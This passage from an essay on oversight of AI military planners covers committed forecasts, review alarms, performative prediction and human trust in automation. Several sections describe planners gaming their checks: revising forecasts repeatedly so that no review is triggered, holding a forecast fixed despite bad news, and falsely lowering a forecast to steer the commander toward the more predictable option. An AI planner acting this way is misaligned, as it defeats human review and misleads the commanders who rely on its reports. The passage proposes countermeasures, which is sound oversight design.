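But a forecast can be so wide that no result can count against it. For example, if the planner divides each day's possible losses into ten bands and gives each band a 10% chance, no result can trigger a review under the 5% rule.

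The doubting officer can still beat this forecast if she has information it lacks. Suppose she puts 70% of her money on one band each day and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine. Her money grows sevenfold if she picked the right band and shrinks to a third if she didn't. If all ten bands are equally likely, she breaks even on average. If she is right half the time, she will need about nine days on average to reach 20. So a flat forecast is vague if a rival can easily beat it, but if no rival can, it may accurately describe an unpredictable war.

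A flat forecast gives the staff little help in spotting a failing plan. Before the operation, they can check how serious this problem is by calculating how often the alarm would sound if the plan were failing. If it would hardly ever sound, they should rely on loss limits and reviews on fixed dates, or ask for a plan whose early stages are easier to predict.

### When the planner revises its forecast

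Suppose the commander moves the river crossing ten kilometres downstream on day four. The forecasts for the original site are now mostly irrelevant, so the AI planner has to make new ones. But if it can replace its forecasts at any time, no one can hold it to any of them.

The ten-day plan shows how a planner could exploit this. The original forecast gives a 20% chance of a setback on each of the last five days. The plan is unsound, and setbacks occur on all five. After the first, the planner issues a new forecast of 40% for every remaining day. After each of the next three, it issues another, raising the figure to 60%, then 70%, then 80%. The officer bets on 60% throughout, but the headquarters resets her total to 1 with each new forecast. Her total peaks at 3 on day six, so nobody holds a review, even though the original forecast gave five setbacks in a row a chance of about 1 in 3,000.

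The table shows what would happen under other rules, with the alarm set at 20.

| Rule | Officer's highest total | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Reset the total with each new forecast | 3 | None |
| Carry the total over to each new forecast | 4.5 | None |
| Carry it over, and allow only one replacement (to 40%) | 15 | None |
| Keep betting against the original forecast | 27 by day eight | Day eight |
| Treat a large revision as a deviation | Not needed | Day six |

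**Dated versions.** Carrying the total over means judging each forecast for the period it was in force. The planner then can't erase its earlier mistakes, and if it reissued the same 20% every evening, the alarm would sound on day eight. But the planner in the example is judged only on its forecast for the next day, which it keeps making more pessimistic. Its Brier score averages 0.26 over the five days, against 0.64 for the original forecast, so its revisions hide most of the failure.

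**A limit on replacements.** If the planner can replace its forecast only once, its choice of new forecast matters more. Choosing 40% lets the officer's total climb to 15, which would set off an alarm at 10, while going straight to 60% would hold her total at 3. A strict limit would also leave the staff with no valid forecast if an honest planner changed its plan a second time. It would be better to allow one replacement in each phase of the operation and require a review before any more.

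Betting against the original forecast catches the planner on day eight, which is fair because the plan has not changed. The planner can still issue updates to help the commander, but they don't affect the alarm. The original forecast should lapse only when people change the plan, and the officer's total should then carry over to the new forecast. Because a planner could try to get around this by recommending a small change of plan after every bad day, the commander should hold at least a short review before approving any change that would replace the forecast.

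**Revision as a deviation.** The revision itself is the earliest warning. A coherent forecaster's probability for an event does not rise on average, just as the officer's winnings do not, so it should reach twenty times its starting value at most 5% of the time.

Suppose the staff asked at the start for the chance of at least four setbacks in the last five days. The original forecast puts it at 0.7%. After a setback on day six, the chance would rise to 2.7% if the planner still expected a 20% chance of a setback on each remaining day. With the planner's new figure of 40% per day, it rises to 18%, about 27 times the starting value, and the staff would hold a review that evening. This works only for outcomes that started below 5%, because no probability can exceed 100%, so the staff need to ask about some unlikely disasters in advance.

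A planner that avoids reviews could leave its forecast unchanged even when it has bad news. The staff should therefore combine this rule with bets against the original forecast. In the example, a planner that kept its forecast at 20% would only delay the review until day eight.

### Forecasts for each enemy move

A planner can avoid some revisions by giving separate forecasts for the enemy's main options before the operation begins. In the river crossing, it might give a 20% chance that the crossing causes more than 100 casualties if the enemy's reserves have moved towards the town by day three, and a 70% chance if they have stayed near the river. If the reserves stay and the crossing causes 150 casualties, that does not deviate from the forecast.

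The planner also has to give a probability for each enemy move. Otherwise it could forecast a disaster for some unlikely move and face no review when both the move and the disaster happened. Suppose it gives a 90% chance that the reserves move, 5% that they stay and 5% that they do something else. If they stay, that triggers a review on day three, before anyone enters the water. The "something else" entry covers moves the planner did not think of. If the enemy makes one, people should know that the planner has no forecast for what follows.

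If the enemy has three options each day, there are 59,049 possible sequences over ten days. Software can store that many, as Deep Green was meant to do with its branching futures, but people could not check them all for forecasts that make no military sense, so a handful of named enemy moves is more practical.

#### Forecasts for the commander's own options

When forecasts depend on the commander's decisions, it is harder to ensure that the forecaster is honest. As with the spare battalion, no one can test the forecast for an option the commander rejects. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, a forecaster scores well by falsely predicting a traffic jam on one road, so that drivers take another road where traffic is easier to predict.

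*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) proposes making forecasters compete, because a forecaster working alone can sometimes improve its expected score by lying. Its example has two options, which here could be a crossing with a 50% chance of success and a siege with a 25% chance. If a planner working alone gave these chances honestly, the commander would choose the crossing, and the planner would expect a Brier score of 0.25. If it falsely gave the crossing a 20% chance, the commander would choose the siege, and the planner would expect a better (lower) score of 0.19, because the siege's result is easier to predict.

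Now suppose two planners are each rewarded only for how much they beat the other by. Pushing the commander towards the more predictable option no longer gives a planner an advantage, because it improves both scores equally. For each option, the commander uses the more favourable of the two forecasts. If one planner gives the crossing a 20% chance of success and the other honestly gives it 50%, the commander crosses, and the planner with the false forecast loses by 0.09 on average.

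Hudson proves that when the planners compete this way and both know the true chances, the commander chooses the best option. In a simple simulation, this kind of training also removed manipulation that a model had already learned. Real planners will not know the true chances, and using the more favourable forecast is risky because AI agents are usually overconfident. Hudson shows that with two planners the commander can average their forecasts instead. The method still assumes that the planners care only about their scores, so it would not work if both planners wanted the plan to continue.

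### Forecasts that change events

Some forecasts affect whether they come true. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on this problem, calls a prediction performative if making it can change reality. If soldiers defending a town learn that their headquarters gives it a 96% chance of falling, they may stop trying to hold it.

More than one forecast can then be accurate. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money after seeing the prediction. A forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would be correct once readers had reacted to it. If a garrison reacted in the same way to forecasts of its surrender, the planner could honestly announce either 10% or 90%. Both have an expected Brier score of 0.09, so the score gives the planner no reason to prefer 10%, the forecast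 that keeps the garrison fighting.

A public forecast can also change behaviour in ways that make it wrong. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a study of prediction markets, explains that when one side seems certain to win, its supporters may not bother to turn out, or the other side may mobilise. It argues that a market price has this effect only once it becomes common knowledge. A forecast that only a custodian and a few officers have read is much less likely to have such effects.

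Secrecy also reduces the planner's reason to exaggerate. Oesterheld and colleagues' results imply that if announcing a forecast moves an event's chance a fifth of the way towards the announced figure, the forecast with the best expected Brier score can be wrong by at most 10 percentage points. If secrecy cuts that influence to a fiftieth, the maximum error falls to 1 point.

They also found scoring rules that make the error arbitrarily small for yes-or-no events, but these rules punish the same mistake far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. No scoring rule can do this for events with three or more outcomes. Keeping the forecast secret and writing its entries as yes-or-no events are both simpler. But the commander still has to see the forecast to choose a plan, so secrecy cannot remove all of its influence.

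### If the enemy steals the forecast

An enemy with a copy of the forecast would know what the headquarters expects to see. If its reserves are forecast to be moving towards the town by day three, the enemy could send noisy columns of lorries that way, keep the reserves hidden near the crossing, and then take the town by day five as predicted. The alarm would not go off, and the staff would trust the plan more than if they had no forecast.

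The enemy could also cause false alarms. If it left the town alone, the headquarters would stop to review the plan on day five, which might be the delay the enemy wanted. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* treats adversarial attacks as a case of the same problem. In such an attack, someone changes an input slightly to get a different result, and here the enemy would be changing the indicators.

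An enemy with a copy of the planner and similar maps might not need to steal the forecast, because it could produce a close approximation.

The staff can choose indicators that are hard to fake. An enemy can easily spare a few lorries and send some radio traffic, but if it moves its heavy guns to the town, it can't use them at the crossing. The staff can also limit the number of copies of the forecast. The custodian could keep the only full copy and give the headquarters a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the document that would no longer match if anyone changed an entry. The headquarters could later use the hash to check that the forecast was unaltered, without holding a copy that an enemy could capture.

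If the staff suspect that the forecast has been stolen, they should stop taking reassurance from events that match it. The planner can submit a new forecast, but patrols should first check the events that matched the old one, starting with whether the reserves really left the river.

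## How commanders react to expected and unexpected bad news

Even if the enemy never sees the forecast, it is useful only if people at headquarters act on it. They have to stay calm when a town falls on schedule and review the plan when the town unexpectedly holds. Experiments suggest that people relying on their own judgement misread both kinds of news, which is a good reason to decide in advance which results should trigger a review. There is much less evidence that people would follow such a rule. The studies closest to the scheme's main assumption found that telling people why a machine might make mistakes can lead them to trust it more than they should.

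### Dropping the better forecaster

Algorithm aversion is people's reluctance to rely on an algorithm, even one that forecasts better than they do. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied it in five experiments. In the largest, 1,036 people estimated the rank of US states, from 1 to 50, by number of departing airline passengers. They then chose whether their own forecast or a statistical model's would determine a bonus of up to $1. Before choosing, some watched the model make ten forecasts, some made ten themselves, some did both and some did neither.

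The model was off by about four ranks on average, and the people were off by about eight. *Reproducing the original findings*, a reanalysis of the same data, reports how many people in each group chose the model.

| What people had seen | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| Neither set of forecasts | 54% |
| Only their own forecasts | 60% |
| Only the model's forecasts | 44% |
| Both | 42% |

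Watching the model forecast made people less willing to bet on it, even though most of those who also saw their own forecasts had seen the model do better. Seeing their own larger mistakes did not make them less willing to bet on themselves. People also seemed more willing to bet on a model against a stranger than against themselves, although this compares separate experiments. If the same is true of officers, those whose judgement the AI planner replaces may be the quickest to abandon it.

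The aversion is far from universal. In the table, more than two-fifths of those who had seen the model make mistakes still chose it. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results on consumers' attitudes to AI, from 76,142 people, and found a small average aversion that depended heavily on context. At that size (0.21 standard deviations), a person judging a human would be more favourable than a person judging an AI about 56% of the time. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) found no aversion when people rated answers to economic questions. According to MIT Sloan, another analysis, of more than 160 studies, found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and the task doesn't need personalisation.

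*Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) suggests that unrealistic expectations may explain some of the aversion. In the airline experiment, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to get 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got 6. A committed forecast might help by showing a commander what to expect. But in a smaller version of the experiment, people who had watched the model said it had done about as well as they expected, so disappointment can't be the whole explanation.

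The experiments also differ importantly from the scheme because their participants saw forecasts that were wrong, whereas a town's fall counts in the forecaster's favor if the forecast gave it a 96% chance. Commanders will still see apparent mistakes, because some unlikely events will happen even when a long list of forecasts is accurate.

### Warning people about mistakes

The scheme assumes that people judge a planner more sensibly if they know beforehand what will go wrong. The nearest test is in *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003). In three studies, students looked at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, and decided whether a camouflaged soldier was present, with help from an automated aid. They trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even reliable aids, unless someone had explained why the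 aid might err.

That is encouraging for a commander who might otherwise panic at the first lost town, but the explanation increased trust and reliance "even when the trust was unwarranted". A planner's explanation for forecasting the town's loss could have the same effect, whether or not it is true. *Modeling Reliance on XAI Indicating Its Purpose and Attention* (2023) takes a more hopeful view of the research, and lists training and explanations of errors among the ways to bring people's trust into line with a system's performance.

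The students learned why the aid might fail, but not how often or when. A war game could test dated forecasts with a design like that of a driving-simulator study, *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019). *The more you know* varied whether the automated car malfunctioned and, separately, how transparent the system was to the driver. In the war game, half the staffs would get a sound plan and half an unsound one, and half of each group would also get the committed forecast.

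Suppose that staffs without the forecast continue 60% of sound plans and 60% of unsound ones. If the forecast raises both figures to 90%, it has only made staffs more trusting. The scheme works if staffs with the forecast continue more of the sound plans and fewer of the unsound ones. A game that used only sound plans couldn't be used to tell these results apart, because staffs would continue more of the plans in both cases.

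Giving commanders some control might also help. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020) reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. Commanders can't be allowed to edit a committed forecast, but they could choose the level of the alarm, or ask for extra entries before the custodian seals the list. It is unclear whether that would feel like enough control.

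### Judging by results, and raising the stake

Outcome bias is the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision-maker could have known. In Jonathan Baron and John Hershey's *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), people rated the same medical decision more highly when the patient did well than when he died, although the doctor had known the same facts in both cases.

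Escalation of commitment is the opposite error, in which people put more into a failing course because they chose it. Barry Staw tested this in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976) with 240 business students. Each played an executive splitting research money between two divisions of a company. Students who had earlier chosen one division to fund, then learned it had done badly, gave that division about $13 million of the next $20 million. The other groups gave the previously funded division about $9 million on average.

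Outcome bias is the more likely error at a higher headquarters, which did not choose the plan and sees mainly its losses. A committed forecast gives the headquarters a record of what seemed likely beforehand. Reviewers could read the plan and the forecast and write down their opinion of both before they learn the results.

Escalation is likelier in the commander who chose the plan. A trigger fixed in advance helps, as abort criteria do, because the commander agreed to it before there was a failure to defend. But a loss that appears in the forecast is also a ready-made reason to carry on. Someone who did not choose the plan should therefore lead the review. (Students who inherited someone else's bad choice did not escalate in the same way, so a commander who thinks of the plan as the machine's might give it up more easily than one of his own.)

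### Weak news and strong news

People also misjudge how much a piece of news reveals. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) gave 500 people clues of 16 different strengths about which of two equally likely possibilities was true. People raised their estimates too little when a clue justified going from 50% to 67% or more, and too much when it justified less than 60%, with the changeover at about 64%. They treated the weakest clues as about twice as strong as they were.

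Augenblick and colleagues fitted a formula to these answers:

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

Strength here is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The table applies the formula to events from the river crossing and the ten-day plan.

| News | True likelihood ratio | Ratio people would act on |
|---|---|---|
| The town falls by day five | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| One setback on a late day | 3 | 2.6 |
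| Enemy guns still at full rate on day three | 12 | 5.8 |

The last row matters most. If one plan in ten is unsound, the guns should raise the estimated chance that this one is unsound to 57%, but a staff judging by feel would raise its estimate only to about 39%. That staff would carry on in the earlier example of when to withdraw, although withdrawing was slightly better. These numbers are only a rough guide because the experiment used abstract clues, started from a 50% chance and put no lives at risk.

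The formula also assumes people get the direction right. The fall of the town is very slightly good news for the plan, but a staff that does not know this will probably treat it as bad. Multiplying the ratios on paper avoids both errors, if somebody worked them out sensibly beforehand.

When the same people could buy clues, they bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones. A headquarters with this habit would ask every unit for another routine report instead of sending a patrol to listen to the guns.

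Experience and having money at stake reduce such errors but may not remove them. Augenblick and colleagues applied the belief-movement test to more than five million sports bets and four million daily prices of share-index options. In both markets, prices generally moved too much long before the result was known and too little shortly before it, though ice hockey was a partial exception. They take this as a sign of the same bias, because news tends to be more informative near the end. A headquarters might similarly overreact to news in the first days of a plan and underreact in the last days.

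### What headquarters watch in wartime

The political scientist Scott Gartner argues in *Strategic Assessment in War* (1997) that wartime organisations cope with too much information by watching a few dominant indicators. They react most strongly when those indicators change quickly. Organisations that watch different indicators can therefore disagree about whether the same strategy is working.

A headquarters like that would handle both of the invented plans badly. In the river crossing, casualties would rise sharply on the day the main force enters the water, and the headquarters would be alarmed even though the planner had forecast the rise. In the ten-day plan, setbacks would continue at the same rate after day five instead of easing, so a staff watching for a sudden deterioration would miss the failure. A dated forecast would let them see on day six that the expected improvement had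 not happened.

The Vietnam War shows what can happen when a military pursues one indicator in place of its aim. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) recounts that the US military measured progress there by counting enemy dead, because captured ground meant little. Units exaggerated the enemy's casualties and played down their own to please their superiors. The count also did not measure the enemy's will to keep fighting, which mattered more. Douglas Kinnard, a general who later wrote a history of the war's commanders, found that only 2% of them considered the body count an effective measure.

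Commanders can evidently keep using an indicator for years when almost none of them believe in it. Agreement with the forecast could become another such indicator. If superiors praise units whose losses match the planner's figures, units will report losses that match. Underreported losses are especially dangerous because they can prevent an alarm when actual losses exceed the forecast. Hospital admissions and requests for replacements are harder for a unit to adjust, so a staff could check casualty reports against them.

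### Officers and experts with AI advisers

US Army research has found that people can trust machines too little or too much. MeriTalk's *When the stakes are high will people trust AI* describes test scenarios by the Army Research Laboratory and the University of California, Santa Barbara, in which people relied on their own judgement over an AI's advice even when the advice was perfect and ignoring it led to bad results.

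USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, studied 17 active-duty aviators who could hand parts of a task to automation. Their stated trust in automation did not predict how much they used it, but they complied with it more when their mental workload was higher. With so few aviators, the study could have missed a modest effect of trust. The result is still a reason not to rely on a questionnaire to predict how officers will treat an AI planner on the eighth day of a battle.

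Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe one team that trusted an AI too much during a war game at the US Army War College in July 2025. The team used Donovan, a planning assistant from Scale AI that ran on the language model GPT-4o. Donovan's first recommendation looked sound but ignored limits on resources, and the team built its thinking around it. Thirty minutes into play, the team realised the plan was flawed, but one member still deferred to it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The delay nearly lost them the game.

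Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o. Their case still shows two problems that a forecast would have to overcome. A planner that ignores a fuel limit will also forecast no fuel shortage, and a team member who has accepted the plan may explain away the first shortage. A trigger fixed in advance would at least require someone else to decide whether the machine's approval still counts.

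In another exercise that month, Army strategists in training wrote policy proposals after an imagined Chinese cyber-attack. They left out Taiwan, and so did the assistant, because the scenario didn't mention it. A reviewer who works only from the planner's list of forecasts could overlook the same things as the planner, so the reviewer should write down what the list ought to contain before reading it.

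Experts with more time were more sceptical. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes an exercise in which technology and regional specialists discussed an imagined Chinese blockade of Taiwan. The organisers offered them a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military actions and explain the likely consequences. The experts immediately wanted to know how the system worked, why it made its recommendations, and how its advice compared with that of the people in the room. Having to question the AI's advice as well slowed the decision.

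The participants were not serving leaders and had no working AI to consult, so the exercise shows only what such people think they would ask. Their questions still pose a problem for judging a plan by its forecasts, because they wanted reasons, and forecasts made in advance provide only a list of predictions and, at best, a record of earlier ones. Some commanders may never accept these in place of reasons.

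Chivvis and Kavanagh also warn of the opposite danger. One participant compared having an AI in the meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table, because people might hesitate to contradict it. Pressure to agree would be greatest when time was short. That fits the aviators' behaviour and suggests that the same officer might question an AI planner before an operation but defer to it once the operation is going badly.

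### "Losses as forecast"

Suppose a screen at headquarters compares casualties with the forecast the AI committed to in advance and shows "losses as forecast". On a day of heavy losses, this could stop a frightened staff from abandoning a sound plan. It could also persuade them that the plan is working, when it means only that casualties match the forecast.

The first five days of the ten-day plan provide no evidence about whether it is sound, so a silent alarm is no reassurance before day six. Even if the alarm set at 20 stays silent through day ten, the chance that the plan is unsound falls only from 10% to 6.6%. For a new planner whose plans are unsound half the time, ten days of silence would lower the chance from 50% to 39%.

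A better display would show how likely the loss was under both a successful plan and a failing one: "Town lost. Expected in 98% of successful plans and 93% of failing ones." Readers could then see that the loss is neither a reason to stop nor a reason for confidence. This display takes a few more seconds to read, and a staff under a heavy workload may still look only for a green light.

The flag also does not show that the losses were necessary. If the planner forecasts 300 casualties because it assumes that supply lorries will travel by day, then 300 casualties match the forecast, even if driving at night would have prevented half of them. Officers normally investigate losses like these, and they should continue to do so whatever the screen shows, without first having to prove that the losses deviated from the forecast.

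People outside the headquarters will not see the flag, because the forecast is secret. When the town falls, the public and most politicians will learn only that the army has lost it, and the government cannot reassure them without revealing that the town was bait. Chivvis and Kavanagh's experts considered a fake video of Taiwan's president under arrest, and thought that public anger could narrow leaders' choices even after someone exposed the video as fake. Real losses under an AI's plan could put leaders under more pressure than a fake video would. The few politicians who can order a withdrawal therefore need to see the expected losses before they approve the operation.

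### When there is no time for a review

A review takes people away from other work while the operation continues. Supporters of military AI expect it to speed up commanders' decisions, but the Taiwan experts' questions would have used some of the time the AI saved. Slower decisions can be better if the extra time reveals more options, as Chivvis and Kavanagh point out, but deciding slowly can also leave a force reacting to an enemy who moves first.

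A staff can work out beforehand whether an alarm would arrive in time. If casualty reports are two hours old when they arrive and a review takes three hours, the alarm can prevent the next irreversible step only if that step comes more than five hours after the events that triggered the alarm. Most of the important decisions in the river crossing probably meet this condition, but almost none in air defence would. Wilcox and Metcalf open with a fictional duty officer who has 60 seconds to approve an AI's recommendation to shoot. The real team in their war game needed half an hour to notice that its plan lacked the resources to work.

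The number of reviews is a separate problem. If an AI starts 50 actions a day, each with its own alarm set at 20, the alarms could cause up to 2.5 reviews a day even when every action is sound, provided the actions last long enough. At three hours each, those reviews would take seven and a half hours. Setting the alarms at 100 would cut this to one review every two days, but the alarms would miss more of the actions that were going wrong.

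Human review therefore suits the campaign plan, and perhaps a few large actions within it. For anything faster, people have to decide in advance what the system will do when an alarm sounds, such as holding fire or returning to base, and then review the actions as a group afterwards. They can time their own reviews in exercises, at night and with late reports, before relying on the three-hour figure or any other.
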